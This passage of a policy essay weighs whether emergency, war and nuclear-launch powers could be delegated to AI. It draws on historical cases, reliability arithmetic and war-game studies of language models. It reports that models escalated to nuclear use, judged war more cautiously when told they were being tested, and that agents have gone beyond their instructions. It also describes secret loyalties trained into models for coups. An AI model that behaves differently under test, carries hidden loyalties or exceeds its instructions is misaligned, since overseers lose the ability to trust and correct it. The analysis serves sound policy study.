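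Voting rules help explain why the 2001 law has lasted so long. Secrecy partly explains why Furtherance lasted, but the 2001 law was public from the start. On a final vote, 51 senators are enough to grant a power like this. If the president vetoes a repeal, though, Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to override, so 34 senators can stop the other 66 from taking the power back. According to PolitiFact, no war powers resolution has ever overcome a veto.

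Even an obsolete authorisation can take years to repeal. The House first voted in 2019 to end the 2002 authorisation for war in Iraq. The next year, President Trump cited that authorisation as legal authority for killing the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. The House voted for repeal three more times, the Senate agreed in 2023, and the repeal became law in December 2025 as part of a large defence bill. Roll Call's *Congress inches toward reclaiming war powers with AUMF repeals* (2025) calls it the first repeal of a war authorisation since 1971.

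The Republican congressman Brian Mast objected that nobody had asked military leaders how the repeal would affect current operations, according to Jewish Insider's *House passes 2026 defense bill, including repeal of Iraq war powers* (2025). His objection was reasonable, and it suggests that old permissions also last because more operations may come to depend on them over time. The 2001 law has no expiry date, and a bill to repeal it has made no progress since December 2025.

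Repealing the 2001 law might change less than advocates hope. Trump did not rely on it when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Goldsmith thinks presidents have developed theories of their own constitutional authority that can substitute for the law. He also thinks Congress has quietly approved and managed the war on terrorism by other means, so presidents have not simply taken power from an unwilling legislature.

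In June 2026 both chambers of Congress passed a concurrent resolution to end the Iran war, the first time both had passed one of this kind. Under a 1973 law, such a resolution was supposed to end military operations without giving the president a chance to veto it. But the Supreme Court had ruled in 1983 that such a measure must go to the president to have legal effect, according to The Star's *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war, rebuking Trump* (2026), and the White House considered the 1973 law unconstitutional. Congress can still refuse to pay for a war. According to testimony published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2021), conditions on funding forced presidents to change their missions in Lebanon in 1983 and Somalia in 1993.

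### Rome's deadline and Weimar's missing one

The Roman Republic gave emergency power an end date. A consul, usually at the Senate's request, named a dictator for a particular task, such as fighting a war or holding an election. The dictator was supposed to step down when the task was finished or after six months, whichever came first. In the best-known story, Cincinnatus left his farm, defeated the enemy and resigned after 16 days.

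A Roman dictator did not declare the emergency that gave him power, and his power ended without a vote. This worked for centuries, but it depended on the dictator not having an army that would help him stay in power. Sulla, who had captured Rome with his own troops, became dictator in 82 BC with no time limit. Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC.

Germany's Weimar constitution of 1919 was looser. If public order was seriously threatened, Article 48 let the president take "necessary measures" with the help of the army and suspend basic rights, including free speech and protection from arbitrary arrest. A majority of the Reichstag, the parliament, could cancel these measures, so on paper they were easier to revoke than the American authorisation of 2001.

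But the president could also dissolve the Reichstag. In July 1930 its members voted to cancel an emergency budget decree, so President Hindenburg dissolved the parliament and reissued the measures. Two years later the government used Article 48 to remove the elected government of Prussia, by far the largest German state. After the Reichstag building burned in February 1933, Hitler's government used the article to suspend civil liberties, and that decree stayed in force until 1945.

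Article 48 alone didn't destroy the republic. President Ebert had used it many times in the early 1920s, partly to defend the republic against uprisings. A time limit might not have saved it either. The Enabling Act of March 1933, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament, was due to expire after four years, but by then the Reichstag had no opposition left to vote against renewing it.

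Under Germany's current constitution, a "state of defence" normally requires parliament to determine, by a two-thirds majority, that the country is under attack. If the authorities can't act at once, the constitution treats the state of defence as having begun when the attack did. Parliament can end it at any time. This delegates authority in advance and takes effect without a human decision, but it gives people legal powers to use rather than starting a military response.

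### Troops at home and a president who can't serve

An early American law, passed in 1792, let the president call out the militia against people obstructing federal law only after a judge had certified that the ordinary authorities couldn't cope. Washington obtained a certificate from a Supreme Court justice before he sent troops against the Whiskey Rebellion in 1794. Congress dropped the certificate requirement the next year, and in 1827 the Supreme Court held that the president alone decides whether an emergency exists.

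Tom Daschle, then the Senate majority leader, later wrote that minutes before the vote on the 2001 authorisation, the administration tried to add the words "in the United States and" after "appropriate force", and that he refused. If his account is right, the addition might have given presidents standing permission to use the army against Americans. The Congressional Research Service notes that the official record of the debate does not reflect his account.

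Eisenhower secretly predelegated authority to use nuclear weapons, but he made public his 1958 agreement with Vice President Nixon on presidential incapacity. If Eisenhower couldn't communicate, Nixon could decide that he was unable to serve. Eisenhower would decide when he was fit to return. Since 1967, the Twenty-fifth Amendment has required the vice president and a majority of the cabinet to agree that a president is unable to serve, and Congress settles the matter if the president disputes it.

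| Arrangement | Who judges that the condition is met | What ends the power |
|---|---|---|
| Roman dictatorship | A consul, usually with the Senate | The end of the task, or six months |
| American militia law, 1792 | A judge, then the president | 30 days after the start of the next session of Congress |
| Weimar's Article 48 | The president | A vote of the Reichstag, which the president could dissolve |
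| Eisenhower's agreement with Nixon | The vice president, if the president can't communicate | The president's own decision |
| Authorisation of force, 2001 | The president | A new law, which the president can veto |

The Roman and 1792 arrangements are the safest in the table because someone other than the person using the power helped decide when it could be used, and the power expired without a new vote. A legislature could place both limits on software as well as on people, but it could also give software a power as loose as the one Congress gave presidents in 2001.

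### Powers that nobody may pass on

Lawyers have long argued that some powers can't be delegated. John Locke gave the classic reason in 1689, which is that the people entrust a legislature with the power to make laws, so it has no right to give that power to somebody else. Grotius's rule about commissions doesn't settle which powers can be delegated, because a subordinate's commission is valid only if the superior was entitled to give it.

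American courts accept that there are limits on what Congress may delegate, but they rarely enforce them. Since 1928 the test has been whether Congress gave the recipient an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court struck down laws on this ground twice in 1935 and has not done so since. In 1936 it allowed Congress even more latitude to delegate in foreign affairs.

Courts have also long allowed Congress to make a rule depend on a fact that someone else must find. In 1813 the Supreme Court upheld a law passed when Britain and France were both interfering with American trade. If the president declared that one of them had stopped, the law revived trade restrictions against the other unless it stopped too. Finding a fact is a much smaller power than deciding policy, and software might be good at it. But deciding whether a group is an "associated force", or whether a protest has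 become an insurrection, is partly a policy judgment, even if the law treats it as a factual one.

The strongest legal obstacle to an AI decision-maker may therefore be private ownership rather than the lack of a human mind. In 1936 the Supreme Court objected especially strongly to giving regulatory power to private parties, whose interests might conflict with those of the people they regulated. The same objection would apply if a company trained the AI that exercised a government's emergency powers and could change it with an update.

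### Scarry's nuclear monarch

In *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014), the American scholar Elaine Scarry argues that the president's sole authority to use nuclear weapons has already taken the decision on war away from Congress. The Constitution requires Congress to debate and vote before the country does great harm to another people. In her view, a president who can kill tens of millions in an afternoon without a vote has the power of a monarch. She adds that conventional war has another barrier, because a leader has to persuade large numbers of people to fight it, while nuclear weapons need only a few crews. She concludes that nuclear weapons are incompatible with the Constitution and that the country must give them up.

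The usual reply is that Congress can't debate while missiles are in the air. Wellerstein takes this seriously, especially for countries that might lose their weapons if they waited. Another argument is that requiring several people to agree would weaken deterrence, because an enemy might hope to prevent retaliation by killing one of them.

Speed is a good reason for letting a president respond to an attack alone, but a weak one for letting a president start a nuclear war alone. Several proposals accept this distinction, including a 2017 bill that would have required a declaration of war expressly authorising a nuclear first strike. Wellerstein suspects that nobody supporting such bills believes Congress would ever approve a first strike, and warns that merely asking for approval could set off a crisis. Members of Congress have also sometimes been more warlike than the president.

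Requiring two or three people to agree is more practical. Lisbeth Gronlund, David Wright and Steve Fetter proposed requiring the next two people in the line of succession to approve a launch, with authority returning to the president alone if they couldn't be reached in time. This mostly answers the deterrence objection, since killing those two people wouldn't stop the president from ordering a launch. Israel reportedly requires two ministers to agree, and Russia is believed to require two out of three officials, so at least two nuclear states seem to think that shared authority can still deter an attack.

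China is believed to require the heads of two committees to order nuclear use, but when Wellerstein described the system in 2019, one person headed both, so the requirement would not have provided an independent check. Two AI systems checking each other's advice could have the same weakness if they were copies of one model.

### When leaders no longer need people to obey

Scarry's point about soldiers applies to every decision of state. In March 1920 rebel troops seized Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as head of the German government. Civil servants ignored his orders, the central bank refused him money and workers went on strike. Kapp gave up after four days. But disobedience had also helped Kapp take power, because senior officers had refused to fire on fellow soldiers to protect the elected government.

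Soldiers' reluctance to obey orders helped end martial law in South Korea after President Yoon Suk Yeol declared it on 3 December 2024 and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. The constitution requires a president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly demands it. Staff barricaded the doors, many soldiers moved slowly, and a commander later testified that he had not carried out an order to drag members out. About two and a half hours after the declaration, 190 members voted to end martial law. Machines that followed the president's orders would probably have reached the chamber before the vote and kept the Assembly from using its constitutional power.

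If a coup needs 20 officers and each independently has a 5% chance of refusing, the chance that all obey is about 36%. If 20 copies of one AI system with the same 5% chance of refusing replace them, the copies will probably all make the same choice, so the chance that all obey is about 95%. Real officers aren't fully independent either, since they watch what their colleagues do. Refusal also often fails to stop an operation. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops into Beijing against the Tiananmen protesters, and the army went in without him.

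The fullest study of this danger is a 2025 report, *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought institute who works on how fast AI might advance, discusses it in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). The report identifies three ways in which AI could help a small group seize power:

- **Open loyalty.** A head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems built to obey that leader personally.
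- **Secret loyalty.** Someone at an AI company trains a hidden allegiance into a model, which the armed forces later adopt. Models might even pass it on if they help to build their successors.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people control much better AI than anyone else has, and use it to plan, persuade, hack or design weapons.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend training AI to refuse to help with coups, having independent auditors search models for hidden loyalties, and sharing powerful capabilities among several institutions. They also say governments should buy military AI from more than one supplier, and no single person should control enough of it to take over the country.

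These safeguards are sensible, but each has a drawback. Wider access to powerful AI gives more people a chance to misuse it. Systems from several suppliers might share a fault, since developers often use similar data and methods. A model that refuses illegal orders must also decide which orders are illegal. A government may order troops to surround a parliament either to put down an armed rebellion or to seize power, and which of these it is doing may depend on a disputed election result. The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic suggests that governments will also resist letting a supplier settle such questions.

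Some people who discussed the report online worried more about AI seizing power for itself, and disagreed over whether a human coup would make that less likely. A coup might well make it more likely, because the plotters would have to trust AI with the seizure of power and couldn't easily bring in other people to control it.

The danger is smaller while armies still need many people for fuel, repairs, food and guard duty, but it is uncertain how quickly that will change. A leader also might not need to replace the whole army if a few thousand reliable machines could hold the parliament, the broadcasters and the main data centres for a week.

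### Advice, decisions and rules that restrain leaders

Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in 2025 that he often asked chatbots for a second opinion. Many Swedes disliked this, but a chatbot's opinion isn't binding. Whether an AI system advises a cabinet or decides for it depends largely on what happens if the ministers do nothing. Software that recommends extending an emergency is an adviser if parliament must vote for the extension, but if the emergency continues each month unless parliament votes to stop it, the software has made the decision and parliament has only a veto. Reformers who want to keep AI advisory should therefore pay as much attention to what happens by default as to who gives final approval.

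The case for delegating a political choice is strongest for rules that restrain leaders. A president who judges whether his own powers have expired has a conflict of interest. Under the 1973 War Powers Resolution, a president must stop fighting after 60 days unless Congress approves. In 2011 the Obama administration kept bombing Libya past the deadline, arguing that the operation was too limited to count as "hostilities". Congress could define "hostilities" in advance, have software track strikes and deployments, and let spending authority lapse on day 61 if the definition was met.

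Congress could correct a mistaken cut-off with a vote, and a short grace period would protect troops already under fire. People would still fight over who wrote the definition and who could change the program, and an enemy might hold out until the deadline, hoping that Congress would not act. Those drawbacks are serious, but the software would only return the decision to elected legislators, who would still decide whether the war continued.

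An automatic rule for removing a president would be much more dangerous, even though it also restrains a leader. A medical program might detect signs of incapacity before the cabinet did, and the cabinet could use its findings as evidence. But if those findings transferred power automatically, anyone who could tamper with the program's data could choose when to remove the president.

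## Does the answer change if AI decides better than people?

Many objections to delegation depend on the machine being wrong or somebody tampering with it. Engineers may fix many of those faults. If software came to recognise an attack more reliably than a tired, frightened officer, keeping the officer in charge might lead to more deaths.

People who accept that AI might decide better than people still disagree about what should follow. Some would never hand over certain decisions, however good the AI. Some would wait until somebody has shown that it is reliable. Others would delegate any decision on which it makes fewer harmful mistakes than people do.

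### Never, not yet, or whenever the machine errs less

In ChinaTalk's discussion, Pranay Vaddi makes a good case for never delegating the use of nuclear weapons to AI. He argues that using them is "inherently a political decision", because a president has to judge how people at home and abroad will react, and brings personal experience and feelings to the choice. If analysis alone were enough, governments could have fed their war plans to a computer long before modern AI.

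Chris McGuire adds that no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and that the burden of leaving the first decision to the president is only a few very stressful minutes. His rule covers only that first decision. Once a nuclear war has begun, he expects leaders to delegate many decisions, and he thinks AI might make some of those about further nuclear use.

A permanent ban also has the practical advantage of not depending on test results. If the rule were "not yet", each government would judge whether its own system was ready, and a government that was losing a war would have a strong reason to lower the standard. A ban is easiest to agree on while nobody has to give anything up. When McGuire suggested in 2021 that the United States should rule out AI for nuclear decisions, Pentagon officials found the idea odd because they couldn't see why anyone would use AI that way.

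The argument for "not yet" rather than "never" is that nobody today knows enough to bind people 50 years from now. Anthropic took this position on autonomous weapons, and McGuire thinks banning them outright would not be militarily viable. Waiting also has few drawbacks at the moment, at least for nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp (2026) report in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that the Pentagon is giving AI for planning, intelligence and office work priority over AI for nuclear operations.

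Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, comes closest to the third position. He would choose a driverless taxi over an average human driver every time, and he expects AI to do much intelligence and targeting work better than a "sleep-deprived 25-year-old" within five or ten years. If he is right, insisting that a person decide means accepting deaths that a machine would have prevented. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) also accept that delegation could make decisions more rational, though they warn that AI might overlook things people grasp intuitively.

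The taxi is a helpful comparison, but engineers can count driverless cars' crashes because the cars make ordinary journeys every day, and nobody can collect a similar record for nuclear war.

### Comparing the harm

The disagreement is partly about numbers. Delegating retaliation to a machine does less harm than leaving it to people if

*r* × *q* × *L_m* > (*f_m* − *f_h*) × *L_f*

Here *r* is the yearly rate of real attacks, and *q* is the chance that people couldn't respond to one in time. *L_m* is the loss from a missed response, and *L_f* is the loss from a wrongful launch. The yearly rate of wrongful launches is *f_m* if the machine decides and *f_h* if people do.

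The left side is the harm the machine prevents, if we generously assume that it always responds in time. The right side is the harm from any extra wrongful launches. The table applies the formula to two imaginary countries.

| | Submarines safely at sea | Weapons that might not survive an attack |
|---|---|---|
| *r*, real attacks | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 1,000 a year |
| *q*, chance that people are too slow | 20% | 90% |
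| *L_m*, loss from a missed response | 5 million lives | 50 million lives |
| *L_f*, loss from a wrongful launch | 200 million lives | 200 million lives |
| Harm the machine prevents, on average | 1,000 lives a year | 45,000 lives a year |
| Most extra wrongful launches it could make and still do less harm | 1 in 200,000 a year | About 1 in 4,400 a year |

The country with safe submarines gains so little from a faster response that its machine would have to be almost as safe as its human decision-makers, or safer. The other country could tolerate 45 times as many extra wrongful launches as the first. This fits the suggestion by Rendall and colleagues that automated nuclear decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. A government that counted only its own dead might tolerate even more, because many of those killed by a wrongful launch would live elsewhere.

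If the machine makes fewer wrongful launches than people, the right side is negative, and delegation does less harm even when people always have time to respond. The case for delegating wherever the machine errs less rests entirely on this result, which assumes that a missed response is a loss. If retaliation would kill millions and prevent nothing, *L_m* is negative, and the machine's speed is a reason not to delegate.

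Delegation may also change *r*, and this could easily matter more than everything else in the formula. Suppose a real attack kills 100 million people. If automating the first country's response frightened an enemy into attacking 1% more often, the extra attacks would kill an average of 1,000 people a year, cancelling the benefit of responding in time. If automation instead deterred 1% of attacks, the benefit would double. The surveys about Estonia suggest that automation can make a threat more believable, but we can't tell from them whether real attacks would become more or less common.

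### Thirty thousand years of testing

Suppose a government wanted to be 95% confident that its machine would launch wrongly less than once in 10,000 years. If wrongful launches happen at random at a yearly rate *f*, the chance of seeing none in *T* years is e^(−*fT*). At a rate of 1 in 10,000, this chance falls to 5% after about 30,000 years. The government would therefore need about 30,000 years of operation without a wrongful launch, which 1,000 identical systems could accumulate in 30 years.

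One wrongful launch during the test would raise the requirement to about 47,000 system-years. Engineers would want to correct the fault, but *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that a correction can introduce a new fault, and that only a long run without failures can give confidence that it hasn't. The paper also cites evidence that about a third of the faults in some large systems each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

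Aircraft designers have a similar problem. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered software that must fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour flights. Testing one copy until its first expected failure would take more than a million years, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

Their paper allows an exception for systems that rarely have to make a decision, because a computer can test many years' worth of those decisions quickly. This exception seems to apply to nuclear warning. NORAD's officers held 78 conferences about possible threats in 1979. At that rate, 30,000 years would produce about 2.3 million alarms, and a computer that took one second to test each could finish in under four weeks.

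Making simulated alarms resemble real ones is therefore a bigger obstacle than computing time. Littlewood and Strigini say that test cases must be statistically representative of what the software will meet in use, and that good results in one environment can't be used to predict reliability in another. In 1978, designers could have simulated millions of alarms without including a failing chip that turned zeros into 2s. Nobody has recorded a real nuclear attack for a simulation to copy.

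Situations that the designers left out matter even if they are rare. If such a situation arises once a century, and the machine launches wrongly in one out of ten, *f_m* is 1 in 1,000, which is ten times the rate that the simulations had supposedly ruled out.

Adding more machines helps less than one might hope. Lowther and McGiffin would require several different algorithms to agree before their system acted. If each wrongly reported an attack once in 100 years, and their errors were independent, false agreement would be extremely rare. But Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can't establish independence at such low failure rates, and that there isn't a strong enough reason to assume it.

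The reliability of some software is easier to measure. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, written at Britain's defence research laboratory, argues that engineers can measure it in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. A ship's defensive gun is a promising candidate because a navy can repeatedly fire practice missiles at it. "Not yet" is therefore a workable rule for that gun, but for nuclear launch it could mean "never" in practice unless governments accepted weaker evidence.

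Supporters of delegation can fairly object that people never had to pass this test. The nuclear-armed states have about 500 years of combined experience without a wrongful launch. By the same arithmetic, that record rules out only wrongful-launch rates above about 1 in 170 per year for each state, and it is subject to survivorship bias because only survivors can make the calculation. So *f_h* is uncertain too, which is a good reason to worry about people but doesn't show that a machine would be safer.

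### What language models do in simulated crises

The best public evidence about AI judgement in a nuclear crisis comes from language models playing war games. Kenneth Payne, who ran the best-known of these studies, told Axios, "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos" (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026). But he pointed out that such models already advise human strategists.

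In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models lead rival nuclear powers through 21 simulated crises. Tactical nuclear weapons, meant for use on the battlefield, exploded in 95% of the games. The models could choose from eight concessions, ranging from a minor one to complete surrender, but none of them chose any. When models backed down, they only reduced the violence.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. This is worrying because a president facing a missile attack also has a deadline. However, Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

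Panda and Reddie (2026) suggest in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that the models escalate because of the text they were trained on. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons to deter others. Panda and Reddie also argue that games between AI models can't show how people would behave. They are right, but a government considering delegating a decision to a model would need to know how the model behaves.

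The design of the game may matter more than the training. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a simulated border dispute in which AI players twice avoided war, even after one side received new nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when that side's instructions were to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their players could write their own moves, whereas Payne's had to pick from a list. If League and Dawson are right, the danger comes largely from the goal a model is given. That would be only partly reassuring, because a government that delegated a war to AI would have to give it a goal.

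A larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found much less nuclear use. It tested eight models on many versions of 76 crisis scenarios and asked every question five times. Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers and making nuclear threats in 8% to 22%. The models were also inconsistent. All five answers matched for only 43% of the questions, and for 24% the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

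A model can be consistent without being cautious. Google's Gemini gave the most consistent answers in the study and also recommended nuclear use most often. Because the questions had no correct answers and the researchers didn't ask people the same questions, the results can't show whether the models make more or fewer mistakes than officers would.

Small changes in wording can greatly alter a model's choices. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models whether to strike a defenceless opponent, using a prompt that deliberately left out morality. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of English runs and no Japanese runs. Five of the other models launched in nearly every condition, whatever the language.

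*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) reports the result that matters most for testing. Twenty models rated their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Adding a sentence that told them this was a test of their alignment with human values cut the average from about 21 to 7. Without that sentence, the chance of success had the largest effect on the ratings of 17 models, but with it, civilian casualties had the largest effect on 12.

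Chupilkin notes that this doesn't prove deception. But if a model behaves more cautiously when something in the prompt signals a test, even millions of simulated alarms could underestimate *f_m*. Fujimoto and Benz go further, saying that no method yet exists to verify whether an advanced model's military decisions would lead to catastrophic escalation.

Newer models may do better than those in the studies. By late 2026 the best AI systems had solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, and often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person more than a day. But people can usually check the answers in mathematics and programming. The same systems still often guess when they don't know a fact, and developers have disclosed cases of AI agents going beyond their instructions.

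Guessing would be especially dangerous in a warning system. Suppose a machine assessed 78 alarms a year and was unsure about one in 1,000. If it guessed in half of those cases, and half of its guesses were "attack", it would launch by mistake about once every 50 years.

### If the machine never made a mistake

If engineers somehow proved that a machine would never mistake a false alarm for an attack, much of the case against it would disappear. But the proof would show only that the machine applied its rule correctly. A machine that followed Furtherance without error before 1968 would have bombed China in response to a Soviet attack every time, whereas an officer might have refused.

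A government could instead give the machine a broader task, such as choosing the response that does the least harm. Its choices would be harder to score, because whether a radar track is a missile is a question of fact, but the decision to accept defeat rather than kill millions of people depends partly on what a country values. Jensen and colleagues note that even experts can disagree starkly about nuclear decisions. Vaddi's argument is strongest here, because a machine can't be more accurate than people about a question that has no agreed answer.

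If a legislature had openly approved the machine, the objection about authority would weaken, but no one with the right to decide on war would have decided on that particular war. The objection about answerability would weaken more, because the people who approved the machine could answer for a launch that followed their rule exactly.

Recall is the hardest problem to remove. Even a machine that identified attacks perfectly would need a way to receive a stop order from someone authorised to give it. People would also need to be able to take back the whole job. If officers stopped practising because the machine was better, a later government might have the legal right to end the delegation but nobody competent to take over from the machine.

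Leaders can benefit from better AI without delegating the decision. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* suggests that highly capable systems might help stability most by exploring how a crisis could unfold, including which military postures make escalation more likely. Leaders could use AI for this work in peacetime, when they would have months to debate the results.

### A machine that can only stop a launch

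A government could let a machine halt a nuclear strike but never start one. Only people could order a launch, but the machine could block it if, for example, independent sensors showed no attack.

An AI veto would check whether there was good evidence for the order. A permissive action link is already a very simple version of such a veto, but it checks only whether the crew has the right code.

A machine that can block a launch but not order one avoids much of the testing problem, because it can't directly cause a wrongful launch, however badly it performs. Suppose the people in the first imaginary country would launch wrongly once in 10,000 years, and the machine would stop nine out of ten of those launches. It would save an average of 18,000 lives a year. If it also blocked one proper response in 100, about 40 lives a year would be lost, since people in that country respond in time to only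 80% of attacks.

However, these figures leave out deterrence. Predelegation makes retaliation more certain but creates more ways to launch wrongly, and a veto does the reverse. If an enemy believed it could trick the machine into blocking retaliation, it might be more willing to attack. A rise of about 18% in the rate of attacks would cancel the veto's benefit. This concern is reasonable because Rendall and colleagues cite extensive evidence that adversaries can manipulate today's leading AI systems.

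A government could reduce this risk by limiting the veto. The machine's power to block a launch might end after a fixed time, or as soon as separate sensors confirmed nuclear explosions, and the president and one other official might be able to override it together. A country with submarines safely at sea could accept the delay, but one that expected to lose its weapons within minutes probably couldn't. That country would be likely to reject a veto, even though its leaders would be under the most pressure to launch on a false alarm.

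Officers might also become less careful if they relied on the machine to catch their mistakes. If they became ten times as likely to order a wrongful launch, a veto that stopped nine out of ten such orders would leave the country no safer. Whoever controlled the software could also block an elected president's launch orders, so the government would have to guard it as closely as the launch codes.

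A veto makes sense only where wrongly holding fire is usually less dangerous than wrongly firing. That is true of a missile submarine, but not of a defensive gun like the one left on standby aboard the *Stark*.
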